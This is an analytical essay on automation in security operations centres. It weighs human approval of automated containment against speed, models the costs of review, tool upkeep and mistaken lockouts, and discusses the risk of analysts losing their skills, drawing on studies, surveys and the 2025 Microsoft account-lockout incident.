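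Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to be careful. Of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts on such tasks.

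*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found that, on easy identification tasks, participants from the US military academy at West Point had about 61% lower odds of following wrong AI advice than members of the public, after adjustment for factors such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

SOC analysts might therefore do better than the average research participant. But the analysts in the phishing trial were professionals doing a normal part of their job, and they still deferred to wrong "benign" verdicts.

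The design of the approval screen may matter too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took effort. If approving an action takes one click and refusing it means filling in a form, a SOC is encouraging its staff to approve.

### What practitioners worry about

In the August 2026 interview study *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, participants rated five risks of language models: hallucination, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. Participants reasoned that an analyst who blindly trusts a wrong answer could let an attacker through, while someone can review a false alarm and discard it. A few admitted that they themselves did not always check a model's output.

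They attributed this mostly to human factors, including inexperience, exhaustion, time pressure, plausible but wrong explanations, and habit. One SOC manager said people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then "skip it again and again", until the model is making decisions and nobody has noticed the change.

Most participants still wanted a person to check a model's output before it took effect, and only a minority would trust a model to decide alone. This is in some tension with the problem of over-reliance, in which people fail to make that check. A majority also wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. Approvers would then have more wrong proposals to review, even though participants named heavy workloads as one reason for not checking.

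Two analysts disagreed about automatic containment. One said that locking an account by accident is "not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day, and that acting late is the greater risk. The other thought automated actions were too risky. Both could be right about different accounts. An office worker can perhaps wait until morning to regain access, but a hospital cannot wait that long for the account that runs its pharmacy software.

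The researchers recorded participants' opinions but did not observe how often they checked anything. They also supplied the list of risks and defined over-reliance as a threat to "necessary human oversight", wording that may have made over-reliance sound more serious. The participants had all used language models and volunteered for a study about them, so other SOC staff may see the risks differently.

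### Reviewing every alert

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates a SOC whose software acts on every alert that analysts don't review. The analysts are assumed to confirm 90% of the true alerts they see and 5% of the false ones. The SOC acted on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events when analysts reviewed 12% of alerts, and on 88.5% and 0.7% when they reviewed every alert.

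The simulation assumes that 2% of events are attacks. For every 10,000 events, full review would miss 17 more attacks but prevent about 1,170 mistaken actions, or 68 for each extra miss. It is therefore worthwhile unless missing an attack does more than 68 times as much harm as a mistaken action. In the earlier example, missing an attack costs 150 times as much as wrongly disabling an account ($90,000 against $600), so full review is not worthwhile for that action. It is worthwhile for isolating the server, because missing an attack costs only 1.5 times as much as wrongly isolating it. Review was not worthwhile for isolating the server at p = 0.9, but only about 12% of the simulated alerts are real. The simulation ignores delay.

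Aljumaily and colleagues' equations do not support their suggestion that the best share of alerts to review lies somewhere between none and all. Both error rates fall in a straight line as the share rises, so if each error has a fixed cost, the best policy is to review either everything or nothing. Reviewing only some alerts makes sense once analysts can choose which ones, for example by starting with the most doubtful. The simulation picks alerts at random, and the researchers acknowledge that a better order would usually improve the results.

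The fall in detection also reflects an assumption more than a finding, because an analyst assumed to recognise 90% of true alerts will miss the other 10%. Real approvers may miss more attacks and prevent fewer mistaken actions. If the simulated analysts had been as accurate as those in the phishing trial were when shown malicious verdicts, full review would have prevented only about 27 mistaken actions for each extra missed attack.

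### Giving software more authority in an exercise

Sign-off requirements can change over time. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which an AI assistant called CyberAlly gained authority as analysts came to trust it. Attackers tried to disrupt a simulated port, for example by falsifying the depth readings that ships rely on, while defenders worked with CyberAlly to stop them.

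At first, analysts checked every alert CyberAlly flagged, and it needed approval for major actions. Later it isolated computers and blocked addresses on its own while analysts supervised, adjusting its decisions when necessary and reversing unintended blocks. The average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes.

This is a useful example of people correcting software after it has acted, but Mohsin and colleagues do not report how many unintended blocks occurred, how long they lasted or whether analysts missed any. The analysts knew they were in an exercise, so they were probably watching more closely than they would in normal work. It is also unclear how much of the time saved came from dropping approvals, because CyberAlly cut investigations from three hours to one as well, and no comparison team kept the approvals.

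Mohsin and colleagues say that the analysts came to trust CyberAlly because it was accurate, but the SOC manager in the interview study described a similar process as a danger. Justified trust and complacency look alike from the outside because people stop checking in both cases.

### The case for wider autonomy and the case for approval

Supporters of wider autonomy mostly cite speed. In *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, Witts (2026) quotes Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSousa, who told a conference in March that a human in the loop is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". He added that a breach can take as little as 30 seconds. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) calls for AI that detects and fixes threats at machine speed.

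No approver can reliably answer within 30 seconds, so an attack that fast needs an automatic response or better prevention. But a break-in is seldom the whole attack, and an approver who answers after ten minutes may still stop the attacker from spreading. Responding faster also does not reduce the harm from a mistake, such as wrongly shutting down a payment service.

By contrast, *The Authority Gap* argues that automation bias "effectively neutralizes" human oversight and that people should audit the rules instead. Its example is an engineer who has to spot a 0.05 mm deviation in a 10,000-line log. Asking a person to do that would be pointless, but a service owner deciding whether the evidence justifies an outage has a more manageable job. In the worked example, asking an approver was still well worth it even though they missed more than half of the wrong shutdowns.

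IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the August Black Hat conference wanted human oversight of high-risk actions. The industry analyst Jon Oltsik told SiliconANGLE that people are still needed to make decisions, but that organisations must think harder about where in the process to put them. A person can catch errors and may also have information the software lacks, such as that the payroll run is tonight.

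The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. DeSousa was talking only about "a lot of defense processes", and the leaders at Black Hat asked for oversight only of high-risk actions. Both could probably agree to disable an employee's account automatically but require human approval before shutting down a hospital system. The harder cases are in between, like the shared server, where the right decision depends on how strong the evidence is. A rule that requires approval for all containment, or for none, will get many of these cases wrong.

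### Accountability

An organisation may want human sign-off for the sake of accountability, even when it makes the average outcome worse. One security chief in the interview study asked who is responsible when a language model makes a mistake: the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor. They said that customers whose files are encrypted by ransomware because of that mistake will not care about the technology, but will "want accountability".

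The formula can estimate what this costs. At p = 0.9, requiring approval before isolating the server costs $15,660 and saves $2,760, so the organisation pays an average of $12,900 each time to have someone answer for the decision. That may be reasonable if the server holds medical records, but it would be hard to justify for an ordinary file server.

Someone can also be responsible for an action without approving it each time. The FBI notes in its advice on standing authority that people answer for the choices they make in advance. This kind of responsibility suits frequent actions with predictable effects. For a rare shutdown whose effects depend on conditions at the time, it is more reasonable to hold someone responsible for the specific decision to shut down.

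Adding a signature can weaken responsibility. Participants in the interview study said analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. The analyst may assume the tool has checked, while the tool's owner assumes the analyst will. An approver with two minutes, a one-line summary and no authority to refuse cannot really answer for the decision, so the signature mainly determines who gets blamed. If sign-off is meant to provide accountability, the approver needs enough evidence and time to disagree, and managers have to accept that some refusals will turn out to be wrong.

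### Making approvers better at catching errors

One remedy is to have approvers look at the evidence and the system at risk, then record a decision, before they see the tool's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this approach reduced over-reliance.

The phishing trial suggests that hiding the agent's verdict until the analyst has made a first judgement would help more with some recommendations than others. Analysts who saw no verdicts caught many more of the attacks that the agent had marked benign. For malicious verdicts, working unaided would change little. It would raise q from 0.46 to 0.52 but also raise r from 0.12 to 0.18, so asking about the service shutdown would be worth about $11,100 on average instead of $11,900. The differences behind these figures were not statistically significant, and the trial did not test showing the verdict after a first judgement.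 Still, a SOC with limited time should probably give priority to hiding the recommendation in cases where the tool advises doing nothing.

Another idea is to show evidence for and against an action, but a related experiment gives this only modest support. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people answered hard questions on which a small AI model had low confidence. They saw the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

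The participants were members of the public, and the questions were not about security. Two rival answers also differ somewhat from a case for and against isolating a server. Still, the result suggests that a more balanced display may lead people to accept more good advice without helping them much to reject bad advice.

Explanations can have a similar effect. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In the interview study, one participant pointed out that a language model can reason convincingly towards a wrong answer, and another that its sources are not always reliable.

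According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A request to isolate a laptop should therefore link to the log entry showing files being rewritten and to the record of who uses the laptop. A paragraph arguing for isolation is harder to check and may merely be persuasive.

For the most disruptive actions, a SOC could require two people to approve. If they judge independently, the chance of stopping a wrong action rises from 46% to 71%, but the chance of refusing a right one also rises, from 12% to 23%. In the service example, the average net benefit of asking rises from about $11,900 to $19,000, provided both answer within the same 15 minutes. The real gain would be smaller, because two people reading the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake, and a second approver who can see the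 first one's answer may just copy it.

These remedies will help little if nobody knows how well the approvers judge requests. A SOC can find out by planting known errors, as Bono did in his trial. For example, it might occasionally send an approver a realistic but wrong request to isolate a practice computer, with the software set to do nothing even if the request is approved. Cowen and Williams recommend simulated events to keep operators alert, which would be a second benefit of these tests.

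The test should include requests that deserve approval, because otherwise an approver who refuses everything gets a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a test has to measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors. In the formula, that means estimating both q and r.

Planted errors give only a rough estimate of q. With 50 of them, an estimate near 46% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and reducing that to five points would take about 380 planted errors. A SOC that planted ten a month would need more than three years to reach that number. Within a few months, it could find out that its approvers almost never refuse anything, but not whether a new approval screen had slightly improved their judgement. Planting more errors would give answers sooner, but every fake request takes an approver's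 time, and approvers who expect one in every batch may check more carefully than usual.

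## When automation adds work: upkeep, mistaken containment and lost skill

Audits and planted errors take up analysts' time, and so do maintaining the tools and repairing their mistakes. To find out whether automation saves work overall, a SOC has to add up these costs and compare the total with the time needed to handle every alert by hand. A simple formula for the daily workload is

W = N[(1 − a)c + a·s·m] + U + E

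- N: the number of alerts a day
- a: the share of alerts that the software closes automatically
- c: the minutes an analyst needs to check a case the software leaves open
- s: the share of automatic closures that analysts audit
- m: the minutes an analyst needs to do a case by hand
- U: the time spent on upkeep of the tools
- E: the time spent repairing errors

An audit takes m minutes because the auditor starts from the original alert and does the whole case again.

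Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day and needs six minutes for each, which makes 100 hours of work by hand. With automation, upkeep takes eight hours a day, and for now there are no errors to repair:

| Policy | Minutes per alert | Hours a day, with upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Close 70% automatically, audit 5% of closures, check the rest in 4 minutes | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 6 = 1.41 | 31.5 |
| Check every case in 4 minutes | 4 | 74.7 |
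| Close 70% automatically but audit every closure | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.4 | 98 |
| Check every case in 6.5 minutes | 6.5 | 116.3 |

The last policy adds 16 hours of work a day. This can happen when the software's report is hard to verify, so the analyst reads it and then repeats most of the searches. With eight hours of upkeep, checking every case saves time only if each check takes less than about five and a half minutes.

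The first policy saves 68.5 hours. Automatic closure replaces 70 hours of manual work with 3.5 hours of auditing, and faster checks save another ten hours on the cases left open, but upkeep takes eight hours. As in Microsoft's phishing trial, nearly all the benefit comes from cases that nobody opens.

Software tends to close the easy cases, so the example is optimistic in assuming that the open ones are no harder than the rest. If the 700 closed alerts would have taken four minutes each by hand, the other 300 would have to take almost 11 minutes each to give the same average of six. If a check still takes two-thirds as long as the manual work, the total rises to about 46 hours and the saving falls to 54 hours.

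Upkeep also matters more in a small SOC. With 100 alerts a day instead of 1,000, manual work would take ten hours, while the first policy would take 2.35 hours plus upkeep. If upkeep still took eight hours, the policy would take slightly more time than manual work. The SOC would need about 105 alerts a day to break even.

Repairs would cancel the time saved in the larger SOC if they took 68.5 hours a day. If each wrong closure caused three hours of extra work, about 23 wrong closures a day, or 3.3% of the 700, would be enough to do this. Even a low error rate can therefore cancel the whole saving if each error takes hours to fix.

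### What upkeep involves

Eight hours of upkeep a day would fill one full-time job. That figure is only illustrative, but many SOCs find upkeep a burden. In Splunk's *State of Security 2025* (2025), 59% of respondents said they spent too much time or effort maintaining tools and the workflows built on them, and 51% said their tools did not integrate well. Splunk sells SIEM and SOAR software, so it benefits when customers replace a mixture of tools with its own.

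SOAR software depends on connections to other tools, which can fail because a password has expired, a supplier has changed its product or the network is down. Bridges, Rice and colleagues (2022), in *Testing SOAR Tools in Use*, cut the internet connection to six commercial SOAR products and started a malware investigation in each. One product completed its playbook with a warning about which queries had failed. Three began but stalled, one of them without an error message, and a cloud-based product could not start. The sixth ran its playbook to the end but produced a wrong result, which is the worst of the six outcomes because an analyst has no obvious reason to look for a fault.

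A changed data format can cause the same kind of silent error. If a firewall update renames the field "source address" to "client address", a playbook that searches for the old name will find nothing, although the records are still there. A person might notice that a busy firewall has apparently recorded no traffic, but the language model that Tsegai and colleagues tested often treated empty searches as a reason to dismiss an attack. Skipping an hour of upkeep could therefore raise E by much more than it lowers U.

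28% of Splunk's respondents said they spent too much time on normalisation, the conversion of logs from different products into a common format. Each new source adds to this work. According to SANS (2025), 42% of SOCs put all their incoming data into a SIEM, often without a plan for managing or retrieving it.

Playbooks go out of date when the organisation changes. The account-takeover playbook described earlier ends sessions in every application on a prepared list. If the finance department starts using a new application and nobody adds it to the list, an attacker could stay logged in to it after the playbook has apparently succeeded. Regular reviews need not take long. Spending two hours on each of 60 playbooks every six months would take a SOC 240 hours a year, or about an hour per working day. However, reviewers can add the finance department's new application only if they learn about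 it.

Suppression rules need similar reviews. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts who constantly receive poor alerts resort to blanket suppression rules, which leave blind spots that attackers can use. A rule takes a minute to write and saves time from the first day, but checking later whether it is still safe means investigating the alerts it was meant to remove.

Missing asset records add work to individual cases, because an analyst has to find out who owns a computer or what runs on it. Suppose the record is missing for 200 of the 1,000 daily alerts and each lookup takes three minutes. The SOC then spends ten hours a day on lookups, which is more than the total time allotted to upkeep in the example. More time on upkeep would reduce the total workload in this case, provided someone records what each lookup finds.

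Building a tool in-house adds further maintenance. Kohgadai reports that 46% of teams that built their own AI tools for the SOC have since scrapped or replaced them. Upkeep probably explains some of these decisions, but a team might also replace a working tool because a better one has come out. Prophet Security, which published the survey, sells an alternative to building in-house.

### Faster investigations and worse tickets

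The internet test was part of a larger study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The US Navy funded the study as a competition with a $750,000 prize. Of the 24 participants, 21 were security or network staff from four Navy SOCs and three came from the laboratory. They spent more than 200 hours investigating staged incidents, with and without a SOAR product.

The tasks followed written procedures. In one, participants decided whether a network alert was real and found the affected machines, which took about an hour by hand. In another, they retrieved a suspicious file, looked up its score on the malware-checking site VirusTotal and recorded a decision. This took about 15 minutes by hand but was almost instantaneous with SOAR, because the software could do every step.

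Four of the six products clearly shortened investigations on average, and the other two were no slower than working without SOAR. The same four also reduced how often participants switched between windows. But all six led to worse tickets, which Bridges and colleagues graded on correctness and completeness. The products often completed a ticket field in one investigation and left it blank in another. Participants may have trusted the automatic entries instead of checking them.

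Across the tests, faster investigations tended to come with better tickets, which suggests that people were not trading quality for speed. The most likely explanation is that both depend on how well the software's connections work. A product that retrieves the right data saves the analyst a search and can put correct information in the ticket. But even the better products completed tickets less reliably than people who followed the procedure step by step.

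Telling analysts to slow down might not improve the tickets much, whereas repairing the connection to the ticketing system could improve both measures. Faster work was correlated with good data and ticketing integration at installation but not with high playbook ratings, so a playbook that looks good in a demonstration may work poorly in practice. These correlations cover only six products, so one unusual result could change them.

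A poor ticket can also shift work to another analyst. If a tier-1 analyst saves 10 minutes but leaves out the list of affected machines, the tier-2 analyst may need 15 minutes to reconstruct it. A SOC that measures only the tier-1 analyst's time would then record a saving even though the total work increased.

On average, participants did slightly worse with the products they preferred. The best-liked product was mediocre on speed and window switching, and its tickets were poor. Participants praised the fastest product for its automation but also complained that it automated too much. Before the tests, automation was the feature they wanted most, but afterwards several worried about losing the chance to check. One asked for "a double check option" before the software closed a ticket.

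Some of the faults would probably disappear in a longer deployment. Each vendor had only 13 working days to prepare, and only the last seven were in the test environment. The products are also several years old. But the study was too short to include the upkeep that follows installation. One participant expected to "spend a considerable amount of time configuring, updating, maintaining the playbooks".

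### How much value SOCs report

Surveys give conflicting impressions of whether AI helps. An article in The Hacker News (2026) that promotes the AI vendor Conifers reports that 71% of SOCs get "some value or none at all" from AI. The figure comes from the 2026 report by SOC-CMM, which publishes a model for assessing SOC maturity and surveyed roughly 200 SOCs between late January and mid-March 2026. About 10% reported excellent value and 19% good value, leaving 71% for the two lower answers combined. That 71% may therefore include SOCs that got a modest but real benefit from AI.

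By contrast, Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) reports that 97% of 500 security professionals saw positive outcomes and 98% said AI reduced alert fatigue. Rapid7, which sells security software, commissioned the survey. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a person who gets some value from a tool could also call the outcome positive.

The workload formula shows what "some value" might mean in hours. Kohgadai reports that 72% of teams already using AI had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. If the team in the example still checked every case but spent 4.5 minutes on each instead of six, its daily workload would fall from 100 hours to 83 hours with upkeep included. That 17-hour saving is worthwhile, but it is a quarter of what automatic closure would save.

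People may also misjudge how much time a tool saves them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown may not recur. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to time the work, especially since the Oak Ridge participants also preferred products they did worse with.

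The Hacker News attributes the disappointing results to fragmented tools. An AI assistant in the SIEM may have no information about which rule an engineer switched off last week, and one in the ticketing system may have none about what the investigation found. Each assistant speeds up one stage, but people still have to carry information between the tools. About 65% of the surveyed SOCs used AI without customising it, and these SOCs reported the least value.

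That explanation fits the university SOC, where the Companion had no information that Cloudflare tunnels were common among students. It also serves the commercial interests of Conifers, which sells a platform to connect the stages. SOCs that customise their tools may already have more skilled staff and better records, which would help them get more out of almost any product. Many SOCs may also be at an early stage of using AI agents, since use grew by 118% in a year, and a team typically pays for installation and training before it sees much benefit. *SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes*, a post on SOC-CMM's own forum, cautions that its year-on-year comparisons are still "relatively short term".

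### When automation locks out the wrong people

In April 2025, a precaution at Microsoft led to account lockouts at many other organisations. Microsoft said in a notice, quoted in Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025), that on 18 April it had discovered it was storing some users' refresh tokens, which renew access without a password, in an internal log. It normally logs only information about these tokens. It corrected the logging and invalidated the affected tokens.

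According to Cyber Security News (2025), the invalidation unintentionally set off alerts about possibly compromised user credentials in Entra ID Protection, part of Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had gained unauthorised access to the tokens. But Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) reports that the alerts led to automatic lockouts, including of accounts whose passwords were not used anywhere else.

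Administrators initially suspected MACE Credential Revocation, a new Microsoft feature that handles leaked credentials and appeared in their systems the same weekend. Cyber Security News attributes the alerts to both the logging error and the new feature. The timing is also unclear. Microsoft's notice dates the alerts to the morning of 20 April, but *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) includes an affected user's audit log indicating that MACE forced a new sign-in on the 19th.

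Each step was reasonable by itself, since exposed tokens should stop working, a possible leak should raise an alert, and an organisation may sensibly lock an account whose credentials have leaked. But the lockouts relied on an alert that Microsoft's own precaution could trigger. A rule that also required a suspicious sign-in would have spared many legitimate users, and an hourly limit like the one in the earlier playbook would have stopped the lockouts after the first few accounts.

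After such a lockout, an administrator cannot safely restore every account at once, because a few of the alerts might be real. If each account takes 15 minutes to check and restore, 274 accounts would take 68.5 hours, cancelling a full day's saving in the worked example. Employees would also lose working time, which the formula leaves out because it counts only defenders' work.

Attackers may also try to mislead automated responses or provoke them into disrupting legitimate work.

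The amount of repair work is hard to estimate because it arrives irregularly. If a serious mistake, such as a mass lockout or a wrongly closed attack, happened once every three months on average, it would have to cause more than 6,000 hours of work to cancel the time saved in that period. Automation could therefore still save time overall despite quite a bad mistake. But stolen data or a stopped payment service may cost far more than the hours spent on repairs.

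A short trial will often miss such events. If they occur independently at that rate, there is about a 72% chance that none will happen in a given month. A SOC that tried the software during a month with no such events would record E as close to zero, although the long-run average of E might be large. It could estimate E better from near misses, such as wrong closures that an audit caught or proposed lockouts that an analyst refused.

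### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper version of this problem in factories and aircraft. Designers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator also has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

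Taking over from an automatic system is difficult for someone who has only been watching it. Physical skills and the ability to recall knowledge quickly both fade without use. An operator also needs to know what has been happening in the last few minutes. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over suddenly has no such preparation, and probably faces an unusual fault that requires more skill than normal operation.

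Monitoring is no easier, since even a motivated person's attention lapses within about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making people keep a written log may not keep them attentive, because they can copy down numbers without thinking about them.

Bainbridge also described an experiment by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to their workload. The result resembles the last row of the workload table, where each check takes longer than the original task.

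These problems also apply to a SOC, with some differences. A chemical process continues while the operator works out what is wrong, whereas most alerts are separate cases that leave a record. An analyst who takes over an investigation can read what the software searched and found, if it kept a good log. But during a fast attack, the analyst may have only minutes to understand a network that software has been handling all night.

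Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The SOAR product that warned about failed queries met this standard, but the one that quietly returned a wrong result did not. She also suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Highly reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get few chances to learn from real faults.

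### Performance when the automation stops

Later experiments tested whether more automation makes failures harder to handle. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that it does. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The evidence comes mainly from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which treated a system as more automated if it took over later stages of a task or did more within a stage.

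The meta-analysis measured how closely each outcome followed the amount of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation usually improved routine performance but made it harder to resume the task by hand. Workload also tended to fall, though the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Six of the 12 studies found a clear reduction, four found no relation, and two found that people felt their workload increase. An organisation therefore cannot assume that more automation will make its analysts' work easier.

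Manual performance suffered most when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Among the six studies that covered this shift, its correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But at most four of them measured such performance, so the exact figure means little. If the pattern holds in a SOC, an assistant that only gathers evidence would do less harm to an analyst's ability to take over than one that also selects the response.

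Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off holds outside simple experiments. In 14 of the 18 studies, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the trade-off with expert operators in a realistic simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study was not a proper test. Neither side studied SOC analysts, who are more like the expert operators than like students but vary greatly in experience.

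The automation in the experiments also broke down completely, so people knew they had to work by hand. A SOC would face something similar if its AI provider went offline. A single wrong verdict is harder to notice, and in that case automation bias is a more relevant risk than a clumsy return to manual work.

### Whether analysts lose their skills

Nobody appears to have measured whether automation causes SOC analysts to lose skill. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that basic security-analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams by 2030. This prediction is not evidence that the erosion has begun.

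The closest evidence from a SOC is observational. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of analyst training, notes that analysts can lose their skill with a tool when they stop using it, for instance after moving to another SOC. Forgetting which menu contains a search function is a fairly minor loss, but forgetting how to form and test an explanation of an attack would be much more serious. The study also describes people who never progress beyond following playbooks, become stuck in their roles and may burn out, so written procedures can hold back learning even without AI.

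Medicine offers a more direct warning about lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* discusses a study of doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found a growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the patients examined.

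*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) had better control over access to AI. Participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their results with AI overstated what they could do alone. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. The experiment varied the cost of asking, but participants still chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have done so more often. Investigating an attack also draws on years of knowledge that a puzzle does not require.

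Beginners could be affected more than experienced analysts, because they have not yet learned the skills. At the university where Banstola and colleagues tested the Companion, 10 to 20 student analysts worked alongside two full-time ones, and routine triage was part of their training. If 15 analysts shared the 1,000 alerts in the worked example, each would investigate about 67 a day by hand. Under the first policy, each would check 20 prepared cases and do only two or three audits from scratch. Some of the lost practice probably does not matter much, since an analyst learns very little from a 50th harmless network scan. But beginners also learn from such alerts what normal activity looks like, and they need that knowledge to recognise an attack.

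The effect on expertise may take years to appear. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. A SOC could likewise do well with AI for several years while its senior analysts catch the difficult errors, then find that nobody can replace them when they leave.

A SOC could test for this without waiting that long. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes measuring analysts' skill before the software arrives, introducing it to randomly chosen teams first, and later testing everyone without it on cases with known answers. A second random assignment could give some teams extra practice and show whether that prevents a decline in skill. The test has to measure performance rather than training hours, because two teams can learn very different amounts in the same time.

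Analysts can practise without the SOC's own tools. *Toss If Perishable* describes training in which people investigate prepared incident data without specialist software or a playbook. This exercises reasoning that would still be useful after a change of tools or during an outage.

Audits can also give analysts practice if they investigate the original alert without seeing the software's verdict. Raising the audit rate in the worked example from 5% to 10% would take another 3.5 hours a day and double the number of cases analysts investigate from scratch. Nearly all of those cases would be harmless, so the SOC should include some replayed attacks.
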